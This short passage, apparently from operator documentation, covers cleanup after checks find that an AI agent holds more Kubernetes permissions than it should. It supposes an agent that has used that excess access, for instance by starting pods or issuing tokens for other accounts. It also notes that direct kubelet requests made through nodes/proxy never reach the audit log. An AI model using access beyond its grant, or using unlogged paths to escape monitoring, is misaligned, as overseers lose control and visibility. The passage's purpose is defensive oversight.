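When any of these checks finds an excess, removing the binding stops further use but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A pod the agent started as `deployer` keeps running, and a token it issued for another account can remain valid until it expires. The operator should search the audit log for the agent's requests since the excess first appeared. Direct requests to the kubelet won't be in that log. If the excess was `nodes/proxy`, the operator therefore can't rule out misuse from the log alone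 and may have to replace the credentials of every pod on the affected machines.
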